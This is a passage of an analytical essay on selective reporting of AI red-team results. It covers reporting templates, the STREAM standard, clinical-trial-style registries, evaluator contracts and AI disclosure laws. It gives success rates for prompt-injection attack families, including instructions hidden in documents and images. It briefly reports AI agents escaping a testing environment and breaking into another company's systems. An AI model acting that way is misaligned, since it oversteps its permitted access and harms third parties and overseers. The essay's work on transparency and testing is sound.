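| Trial unit | Prompt, campaign or repetition of the whole procedure | Yes |
| Sample size | Exact number of independent trials in that unit | Yes |
| Event count | Exact number of harmful results in the same unit | Yes |
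| Responses per prompt | Exact number | Yes |
| Correlation | How alike the results of related trials are | If trials are related |
| Effective sample size | How many independent trials the sample is worth | No |
| Upper bound | The highest failure rate that fits the result | No |
| Adjusted upper bound | The same, allowing for related trials | No |
| Smallest detectable difference | The difference the test should be able to find, fixed in advance | For comparisons |
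| Power | The chance of detecting that difference | No |
| Evidence threshold | How strong the evidence must be, given the cost of errors and prior beliefs | For release decisions |
| Success rate on an unsafe model | Measured on a model known to be unsafe | For clean results |
| Success rate on an acceptable model | Measured, or at least given a limit | For clean results |
| Discrimination | How well one trial separates unsafe models from acceptable ones | No |
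| Likelihood ratio | How far the result should shift the odds | No |
| Claim | The strongest claim that the test supports | No |
| Coverage | How far the prompts differ from each kind of real use | No |
| Consistency | Whether results hold when testers reword the requests | No |
| Gap on new attacks | The success rate of attack families that the tester held out | After a fix |
| Rarity | Whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test | For rare harms |

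The power field is easy to misuse. The CONSORT guide warns that calculating a trial's power from its own results has no value and may mislead readers. Testers avoid this problem only if they calculate power from the difference they fixed in advance, as Kaur intends.

Kaur writes that a lab already holds all the data the template requires. That should be true of the six fields marked "yes", but a lab has to run extra tests to measure the two success rates on reference models.

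The template also has no field for the judge, the exact model version and settings, or discarded runs. This is odd, given how much Kaur stresses the scoring rule elsewhere. The template describes only one test, so a developer that ran five could truthfully fill it in for the one with the most favorable result and never mention the others.

Kaur's review of nine developer documents suggests that even basic counts are rare. Only one result had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, presumably the one for Claude 2, and no document gave the information about related trials that readers would need to interpret such a count.

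The review is preliminary. Kaur describes it in two sentences, doesn't explain how the documents were chosen or searched, and promises a separate full audit. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, and some developers have since done better, as Anthropic did with its coding result for Opus 5.

### STREAM and an audit of three model reports

STREAM is the closest thing to CONSORT for AI safety tests. It is a standard for reporting how well models do on tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

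Under STREAM, developers report the number of questions, the versions tested, the safeguards that were active and the number of runs. They also describe the judge and say whether anyone compared its scores with those of experts or another automated judge, which fills a gap in Kaur's template. McCaslin and colleagues expect both the average and the highest score to be informative usually, because one dangerous answer can matter more than a typical one. Developers must also give results under other test conditions or state that they tried none, partly to discourage cherry-picking.

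STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) and leaves out red-teaming, though McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to apply there too. The standard also applies only to tests a developer chooses to report, so a company could leave out the test with the worst result and still get full marks on every test in its system card. Full marks would not show whether the model is safe, since STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting.

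*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its summary combines some of the criteria, leaving 23. Eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

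Individual tests did worse than this combined score. The best-reported test in the Gemini document at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Opus 4 document met 11 of 23.

A missing detail can change what readers conclude. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, so o3 seemed no more capable. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers later ran both models on a harder version that required picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and the designers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But few readers could have guessed that the easier format might hide an improvement.

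The audit covered only three reports, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed, and all of them came out before STREAM existed. All three auditors had helped write the standard, although they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The audit also left out red-teaming, so its scores don't measure how completely developers report attacks.

### A complete denominator can still mislead

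In the flow diagram above, 60 of 1,000 scored attempts succeeded, a rate of 6%. Suppose the company adds 9,000 attempts with old attacks that it knows its safeguards block. All of them fail, so the success rate drops to 0.6%, even though the company discloses every attempt and the model is no safer than before.

| Attack family | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | 500 | 10 | 2% |
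| Instructions hidden in documents | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Instructions hidden in images | 200 | 35 | 17.5% |
| Old attacks, already blocked | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |

The padding also makes the result look more precise, because the margin of error shrinks from about 1.5 percentage points on the original 6% to about 0.15 points on the 0.6%.

Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model by what counts as a success, how likely each goal is to come up, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Adding thousands of old attacks changes those conditions, so the two rates estimate different quantities. Neither rate is wrong, but only the first describes someone who would use attacks that might work.

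A developer can have honest reasons to run the 9,000 attempts. It should check that old fixes still hold after an update, and automated tools make it easy to try thousands of known attacks. Honest testers also use different mixes of attacks. In the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, for example, any overall rate would depend heavily on how many of the mostly useless fixed disguises the testers included.

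The simplest remedy is to report each attack family separately, as in the table. A reader can then ignore the old attacks and see that hidden instructions in images are the main weakness. This works only if the developer doesn't merge the families. Putting the image attacks and the old attacks into one family called "automated attacks" would give a combined rate of only 0.4%.

If the developer wants a single figure, it can fix the weight of each family before testing. The overall rate is then the sum of each family's weight multiplied by its success rate. With weights of 30% for each of the first three families and 10% for the old attacks:

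0.3 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 17.5% + 0.1 × 0% = 7.35%

The expected result is the same whether testers make 100 or 9,000 attempts with old attacks. Choosing the weights still takes judgment, and a developer could give the old attacks 90%, but readers would see that choice and could object to it. An attacker who knows which family of attacks works best will use only that family, so the 17.5% may be more relevant than any average.

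Developers give readers the most freedom to reanalyze results by publishing one row for each goal, with its harm category and the number of attempts and successes in each attack family. Anyone can then apply other weights, count the goals reached or estimate how similar the results within each goal are. If the 9,000 extra attempts all target the original 52 goals, the testers have still reached 18 of them, or 35%. But if the developer spreads the extra attempts over 450 new, easily defended goals, the share falls to 18 of 502, or 3.6%. Readers need the harm categories to notice that the new goals caused the drop.

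Critics can manipulate the mix as well. Someone who tries only the image attacks will get a rate of 17.5% and might publish it as the model's failure rate. The same breakdown by family would show what they left out.

### Counts and attack content

Developers have good reason to withhold prompts and transcripts, which attackers could copy, but that risk seldom justifies withholding counts. An entry such as "Goal 17, chemical weapons, 20 attempts, four successes" contains no usable instructions.

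Publishing counts can give attackers some help. An attacker could learn from the table above to start with images, and from a count of tries whether repeated attempts are likely to work. To limit this, the developer can use broader families, or delay the breakdown until it has fixed the weakness. But it should publish the overall count at once and set a date for the rest, because otherwise it could delay the breakdown for as long as the model is on sale.

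Readers who see only counts can't tell whether the goals were realistic or whether the judge was too lenient. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the dangerous parts blacked out and a note on how typical it is. Reed and colleagues add that one example is much less likely than the whole test to end up in a model's training data and spoil later results.

An auditor can check what a developer doesn't publish. Under STREAM, a developer may leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body makes a public statement about them. For a red-team test, the auditor would need access to the logs, goals, prompts, responses and judge's instructions, probably on a secure system that the developer controls.

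The auditor could count the runs, read every discarded one and rescore a random sample of the failures. In the invented test, suppose the auditor rescores 300 of the 940 failures and finds no missed success. The judge has then probably missed no more than about 1% of them, or nine successes, which would raise the rate from 6% to 6.9% at most. The auditor can publish that conclusion without revealing a single prompt. (Whether the developer handed over the logs of every test is a separate question, and an auditor can't settle it without a list that someone else keeps.)

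### What it costs

Recording every run of an automated test takes almost no effort, because the software can save the version, settings, response and score. McCaslin and colleagues tried to design STREAM to add little work to a rigorous test. They found that developers could meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template.

Checking takes longer. The expert in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues spent an average of 87 minutes checking eight items per manuscript. If each test took as long as a manuscript, checking 50 tests for one system card would take one person about 73 hours, or two working weeks. That is little time for a company that spends months testing a model, but it could be hard to fit into the last few days before a release.

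Counting attempts is harder when people explore a model by hand. A specialist who follows hunches for a week shouldn't have to stop and classify every message. The team can report the number of testers, their hours, their access and every weakness they found, and keep the raw logs for an auditor. Only tests that support a published rate or a release decision should need a full account of every attempt. An outside researcher with no staff can state how many models and goals they tried and how many attempts they made.

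The bigger drawback may be damage to a developer's reputation, since critics can quote whatever it discloses, such as the 78.6% Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6. A shared template would reduce this damage, because customers comparing two companies would see one company's bad number next to the other's blank fields.

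## Public registries of red-team tests

An auditor can check every log a developer hands over and still not know whether the developer ran other tests. A registry solves this by recording each test before anyone knows its result. Someone other than the tester keeps the record, and anyone can search it. If a result never appears, readers still know that someone planned the test, who was responsible and when the result was due. They need to know this to treat silence as bad news, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer does.

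### How a registry differs from other records

In 2004, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) cites the case to argue for a complete public register of trials and the release of all results. A database of results alone would not have been enough, because a company that wants to hide a result won't submit it.

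| Record | When an entry appears | What readers can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Results database | When someone submits a result | How many results nobody submitted |
| Leaderboard | When the operator publishes a score | How many scores stayed private |
| Incident database | When someone reports harm from a product | Which tests the developer ran |
| Registry | Before the test starts | Whether the eventual result is correct |

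### The journal editors' rule

In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a randomised trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it in a member journal, as Medical Xpress' *Some discrepancies exist between outcomes indicated in trial registration and later publications* (2009) explains. An entry lists the primary and secondary outcomes and when the researchers will measure them.

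Mathieu and colleagues then checked 323 trial reports published in 40 often-cited journals in 2008. According to NEJM Clinician, 28% of the trials were unregistered, 14% were registered only after they finished, and 12% were registered without a clear primary outcome. That left 147 adequately registered trials. The published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of these (31%), and the change favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of the 23 cases where its effect was clear, as Prieto and colleagues report. So readers could confirm that researchers had kept to their planned outcome in only 101 of the 323 trials.

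Registration later became almost universal, at least in some samples. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covers 559 published trials, of which only four were unregistered. But 92 were registered after completion, 74 had no clear primary outcome in the registry, and a third of the remaining 389 changed the primary outcome they had registered.

*Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* suggests that journals' registration requirement helped a little. Primary outcomes differed from the registry in 34% of trials in journals that required registration, compared with 58% in journals that did not. The comparison covers 71 articles, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

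### Fewer positive heart trials

The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. All the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

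Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have looked positive, close to the rate among the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop in the success rate. Researchers hadn't switched to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Drug companies hadn't withdrawn either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Unpublished failures can't explain the drop. They found ten unpublished trials, and even if all ten were early failures, the earlier success rate would still have been 43%. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI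 had become more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

The choice of outcomes also changed. By a rough count from the paper's tables, 16 of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or artery width instead of death or illness, compared with 4 of the later ones. But this doesn't explain the drop, because successes also fell among the trials that did measure death or illness, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

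Timing is a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, so they can't have registered before they began. Registering after a trial begins but before publication makes it harder to switch outcomes, but much less so than registering beforehand. Every later trial registered and no earlier one did, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't show causation. The 8% may also be unusually low, since *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment. Registration probably accounts for some of the drop, but nobody can say how much.

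### The US law of 2007 and its unused fines

The journals' rule covered trial plans. A 2007 US law also requires sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The government took another decade to specify which trials the law covered. In February 2020, a federal court extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

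In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials they could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%) and, including late reports, for 2,686 (63.8%). Drug and device companies did better than universities, and the US government's own trials did worst, at 31.4% on time. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day per trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion, but they found no record of any fines.

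The newer figures are not much better. In Europe, a law in force since 2022 also gives sponsors a year. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes how well the first trials under it complied. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) gives French figures, and *FDA Calls for Disclosure of Clinical Trial Results* gives the FDA's latest estimate.

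| Trials | Results on time | Results posted at all | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, due by September 2019 | 41% | 64% | DeVito and colleagues |
| US, likely covered by the law, 2026 | Not given | 70% | *FDA Calls for Disclosure* |
| Europe, first 234 due under the new law | 50% | 58% | Bruckner |
| France, public sector, completed in 2021 | Not given | 21% within three years | Prescrire |
| France, private sector, completed in 2021 | Not given | 69% within three years | Prescrire |

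Some sponsors comply in name only. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes European trial summaries with redacted data, no participant numbers or a note that analysis was still under way.

The FDA has been slow to punish sponsors. It first sends a private warning, then a formal notice, and can fine a sponsor that doesn't correct the problem within 30 days of the notice. By April 2026 it had sent 232 warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices still showed no fines against the eight recipients. The agency sent letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). When campaigners petitioned for tougher enforcement,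 the FDA agreed to publish its warnings but declined to impose fines (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* expects that most of them had never heard from the agency about this duty. The FDA blames the gaps on the hiding of negative results, but Wicks and Clissold think missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility are more common causes. If they are right, reminders should help, and RAPS reports that reminders did help in Europe. European regulators now plan to go further. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reported new enforcement measures in late November.

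A registry lets outsiders identify missing results even if sponsors often ignore it. DeVito and colleagues could list 1,523 unreported trials by sponsor, and the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* was still tracking overdue trials in November 2026. Both could find these trials by computer because the government had used fields in the registry to define which trials were covered.

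### What AI has so far

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has some of a registry's functions. The firm runs new models on its own safety benchmarks and promises to "publish every result". In early December 2026, the tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. A developer can't keep a bad score off the tracker by leaving it out of a system card.

But the tracker lists results, not planned tests. It has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and nine for GPT-6.2 Sol, although both reports have the same date. Readers can't tell from those totals whether Gray Swan decided not to run the other tests on Sol, hasn't finished them or had technical trouble. They would know if Gray Swan registered each planned test with a due date. Someone else would also have to hold the entries, because Gray Swan currently both runs the tests and keeps the records. The promise also doesn't cover tests that developers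 run themselves.

Other AI records have larger gaps. FAR.AI's leaderboard includes failed attacks but shows only finished tests. Chatbot Arena's operator knows how many private variants each company has tried, but the public doesn't. Developers can decline to submit results to shared evaluation databases, a weakness that medical databases also have. Developers' safety frameworks do announce some tests in advance, but the developers hold the documents and can revise them. Zhu found that they often do so without announcing the changes.

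### Designing a registry for red-team tests

The simplest rule would require a developer to register any test whose results it wants to cite in a system card, rely on for a release decision, or show to a customer or regulator as evidence of safety. The developer could still run exploratory tests without registering them, but it couldn't cite their results as evidence that a model is safe.

This rule removes most of the benefit of picking a lucky run. The unsafe model from the earlier example fails on 1% of requests and passes a test of 100 new prompts 37% of the time. If its developer runs five unregistered tests and then registers a sixth, the model still has only a 37% chance of passing the sixth. If the developer registers all six, readers can see how many tests there were.

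Whoever runs the registry needs only to date entries, keep files sealed and publish them on schedule, not to judge the tests. The UK's AISI has the technical knowledge, but it tests models itself and would be registering its own work. A library or standards body would be better. In the United States, the National Library of Medicine checks the quality of clinical trial results, while the FDA enforces the law.

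Each entry also needs to name an accountable person. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for individual accountability in medicine, and the confusion that Wicks and Clissold describe is a good reason to adopt the idea for red-team registries.

Results should be due much sooner than in medicine. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra two months apart, so a one-year deadline would often pass after customers had switched to a newer model. A reasonable rule would make results due on the day of release or 60 days after the planned end of the test, whichever comes first.

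### One entry, from registration to overdue notice

Suppose the company that wants its version B to send emails without human approval registers the attack plan it wrote for that decision.

| Field | Entry | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | RT-0412, 1 March, before the first attempt | At once |
| Tester | The company's red team, with its head named as responsible | At once |
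| Subject | Leaks of private data by an email agent | At once |
| Size and main measure | 60 campaigns, share that succeed | At once |
| Planned end | 20 March | At once |
| Results due | Day of release, or 19 May if earlier | At once |
| Model | Version B, final build | At release, or after six months |
| Decision rule | Unapproved emails only if no campaign succeeds | At release, or after six months |
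| Full plan | A hash at first, with the text sealed | 90 days after results fall due |
| Prompts and details of attacks | Sealed separately | To an auditor only |

The company releases version B on 15 April and lets it send emails without approval, but posts no result. On 16 April, the registry's software marks the entry as overdue and writes to the head of the red team. The company has 30 days to post the result or request a delay. It does neither, so on 16 May the registry publishes a notice:

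> The result of RT-0412 has been overdue since 16 April. The company planned 60 attack campaigns to decide whether version B may send emails without a person's approval. Its plan allowed this only if no campaign succeeded. The company released version B on 15 April with the ability to send emails without approval, and has posted no result. The registry has not examined the test.

A customer who reads this knows that the company either got a clean result and failed to post it, never finished the test, or broke its own rule. In any of these cases, the customer has reason to ask what happened before giving the agent access to private data. On 14 July, the registry makes the plan public, and another team can run its own 60 campaigns if version B is still on sale.

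The registry could also show each developer's overdue entries next to its finished ones, so that a customer reading one good result would see how many others were missing. Fines might speed up reporting, but medicine's experience suggests that a registry shouldn't depend on a regulator's willingness to impose them.

### How much to read into silence

A missing result may be a clean one that the developer carelessly failed to post. Suppose a developer registers five tests of 100 prompts each and posts one clean result, while the other four become overdue. If it would have posted every clean result, each of the other four tests must have included a successful attack, and the chance that the model is unsafe rises from 50% to 99.9%. If the developer instead loses track of 30% of its clean results, the chance rises only to about 87%.

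This is still far above the 29% that a customer would calculate from the one published result. Readers can infer more from a missing result when developers report more reliably, so reminders help readers even when the result stays unpublished.

### Thousands of runs a day

A registry should have one entry per test, giving its plan and main measure, however many runs the test contains. If a lab that starts 3,000 automated runs a day had to register each run, it would file more than a million entries a year, too many for anyone to read. If the lab instead registers each test, and publishes six system cards a year that each rely on 50 tests, it needs 300 entries. At half an hour each, that is about four weeks of one person's time.

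Checks that the lab repeats every night could share one standing entry, with totals due each quarter. In medicine, too, the strictest duty covers only a small share of registered trials. DeVito and colleagues found that 93% of the 316,342 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in September 2019 fell outside the reporting law.

The threshold lets a developer use unregistered tests to find out which attacks its model resists, and then register only tests of those attacks. The registered results will be accurate but narrow. To make the gaps visible, the registry could give every developer the same list of harm areas for each major release and require an entry under each area, even if the entry is "no test planned".

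### Vague and late entries

Vague entries are common in medical trial registries. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 13% of 413 trials had registered primary outcomes too vaguely to compare with the published ones. Software can reject an entry that omits the number of attempts or the measure, but it can't determine whether "harmful response" has a usable definition. Developers will probably define their terms more carefully if they know outsiders will later read the sealed plan.

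Late registration may be harder to prevent for red-team tests than for clinical trials, because an automated test has no patient records to show when it began. Even with such records, 37% of the COVID-19 drug trials that Kapp and colleagues studied had registered after they started, and more than a third of those were over 30 days late.

For tests with fixed prompts, the registry could issue a random number after it dates the entry, and the tester would have to use it to draw prompts from a large sealed pool. Anyone who ran the test before registering it would then have used the wrong prompts. An outside body would need to hold the pool, because otherwise the developer could train on it. In campaigns, the random number could decide which tester attacks which goal, but this would protect less well because the testers may already have practised.

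### Leaks to attackers and competitors

A registry entry can reveal that a company has a new model or is worried about a particular attack. Using code names and naming only broad harm areas can prevent most of these disclosures, and the model's identity can stay sealed until release.

Attackers could also use the overdue notice to identify tests that may have gone badly. A developer that has found a serious flaw should be able to get a delay of up to 90 days to fix it, if an auditor confirms the reason. The registry would show the delay and its end date. US law allows similar delays for clinical trials, and 666 trials had official permission to report late when DeVito and colleagues did their count. Attackers could still guess that a delayed test found something, but if the product is already on sale, they can look for weaknesses themselves.

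Any registration threshold based on published claims will miss a dangerous flaw that a developer finds during exploratory testing and never mentions. Registering every exploratory session would make such a flaw hard to find among thousands of entries. A separate rule requiring developers to report serious flaws, however they found them, would work better.

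## Who decides what is published: contracts and laws

A contract with the developer can forbid an outside red team from disclosing its results, even if the team fixed its plan in advance, logged every attempt and entered the test in a registry. These three reforms all assume that whoever holds an unwelcome result is free to publish it. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and that outsiders rarely see the contracts.

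If a developer hires five teams and can veto their reports, it can release one clean result and withhold the other four. This misleads customers in the same way as if the developer had run all five tests itself and released only the clean result.

A developer can also prevent a test from happening, in which case publication rights don't help. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

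### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reports, based on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

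Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published until at least 5 October, according to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters story, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their findings and what they publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

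Anthropic concedes a lot in its reply. Even a temporary right to approve a report is editorial control, and a new firm is probably the least able to refuse to grant it.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are much closer to what Amodei had promised.

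Evaluators can also hold back when no contract clause requires it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges a similar pressure, since METR depends on good relationships with companies and this affected how it designed the project. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". This seems to mean that a company that disliked the findings could leave without readers learning of it. METR did well to disclose the option, but readers still can't tell how many companies used it.

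### How clinical trial contracts read

In medicine, the committee of journal editors that made trial registration a condition of publication also tells researchers to avoid agreements that limit their access to the data or their freedom to publish. The 2007 US law on trial results allows such agreements, but sponsors who post results on ClinicalTrials.gov must state whether an agreement restricts the lead investigator from discussing or publishing those results.

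Trial protocols often describe the terms, so researchers have been able to read some of them. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 company trials that the Danish ethics committees in Chan's study had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols described constraints on publication. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, the manuscript needed the sponsor's approval, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints.

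A larger study suggests that such terms remained common. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, checked 647 protocols approved between 2000 and 2003 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to review or reject manuscripts. Because this total combines two very different rights, it is a poor guide to how many companies could block an article. More worryingly, of 25 trials whose articles suggested that the researchers had been free to publish, 18 had a publication restriction in the protocol.

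Neither study shows how often companies used these rights. It would be hard to find out, because a researcher who expects a veto may never write the article.

AI has no journals to set such terms, but the disclosure rule would be easy to copy. A registry entry could state whether the tester may publish the result without the developer's consent, and a customer could then give less weight to tests that require consent.

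### What the laws make developers report

A law could override these contracts by requiring developers to disclose the results themselves. Whether the law would prevent selective reporting depends on whether it covers failed attempts, unfavourable tests and changes of plan.

| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | Publicly? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report for each covered model, with evaluation results | The EU's AI Office | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the law behind the Code |
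| California's SB 53: publications | A safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments at each release | The public | Yes, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53: incidents | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only in anonymised yearly summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, the state for incidents | The framework | $1 million for a first violation |

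The EU Code comes closest to covering all three. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Their Model Reports include random samples of the inputs and outputs from their evaluations, so they can't show the AI Office only the transcripts they like. A small sample can still miss rare successes. If 6% of attempts succeeded, five random transcripts would include no success 73% of the time (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73). Signatories also pass on available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as confidentiality agreements allow, so a restrictive contract can still keep a report from reaching the AI Office. Under the Code, those evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

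When signatories update a Model Report, they add a changelog. Zhu found that developers' changelogs and announcements missed most material changes to safety frameworks, which suggests that the AI Office should also ask for marked-up text.

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. An unfavourable assessment should therefore appear in some form. But a developer can leave out the number of failed attempts and any test its framework doesn't call for. It must publish and justify material changes to the framework within 30 days, but the law has no provision for changes to the plan of a single test.

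SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor might argue that reporting one clean result picked from five tests is misleading. If a court agreed, the ruling would be a useful precedent for red-teaming, but only for catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law defines critical incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The public had to rely on an investigation whose terms OpenAI had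 agreed to. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions fixed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

The New York duties in the table come from a summary by The Paypers (2026), *New York RAISE Act*. They apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A safety framework doesn't include the developer's test results.

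Illinois goes further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can read the logs behind a summary. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework could approve a developer that did so and published only its best result. The audits will do much more to limit selective reporting if auditors also get a list of every test.

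Bills in Congress, such as the FRONTIER Act, impose no duties unless they pass. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies, but this was still a proposal in late November 2026.

The penalties also differ greatly in size for large companies. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, while a 3% penalty is $300 million. Medicine's unused fines suggest that the size of a fine matters less than whether anyone imposes it.

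### A testing framework that the public can't read

The US government has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before their release. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the government finished the document on 1 August 2026 and previewed it with a selected group of companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right have asked the White House to publish it.

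The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the Trump administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government may therefore know far more about these models than the public does, but outsiders can't tell whether the framework asks developers for every test or only the ones they choose to submit. If a company announces that the government reviewed its model before release, customers don't know what the review involved. The nonprofit relied on the same act that Turner's team had used to get the FDA's antidepressant reviews.

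The good reasons for keeping some of this secret apply more to the contents of tests than to the rules for choosing and reporting them. Test prompts lose their value once developers can train on them, and some tests may draw on classified information. The government has also already shown the framework to some of the companies whose models it covers, so secrecy does little to stop those companies from preparing for it.

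### Which results contain secrets

Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator with access like an employee's may learn how a company trains its models, and that information would be valuable to a rival. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

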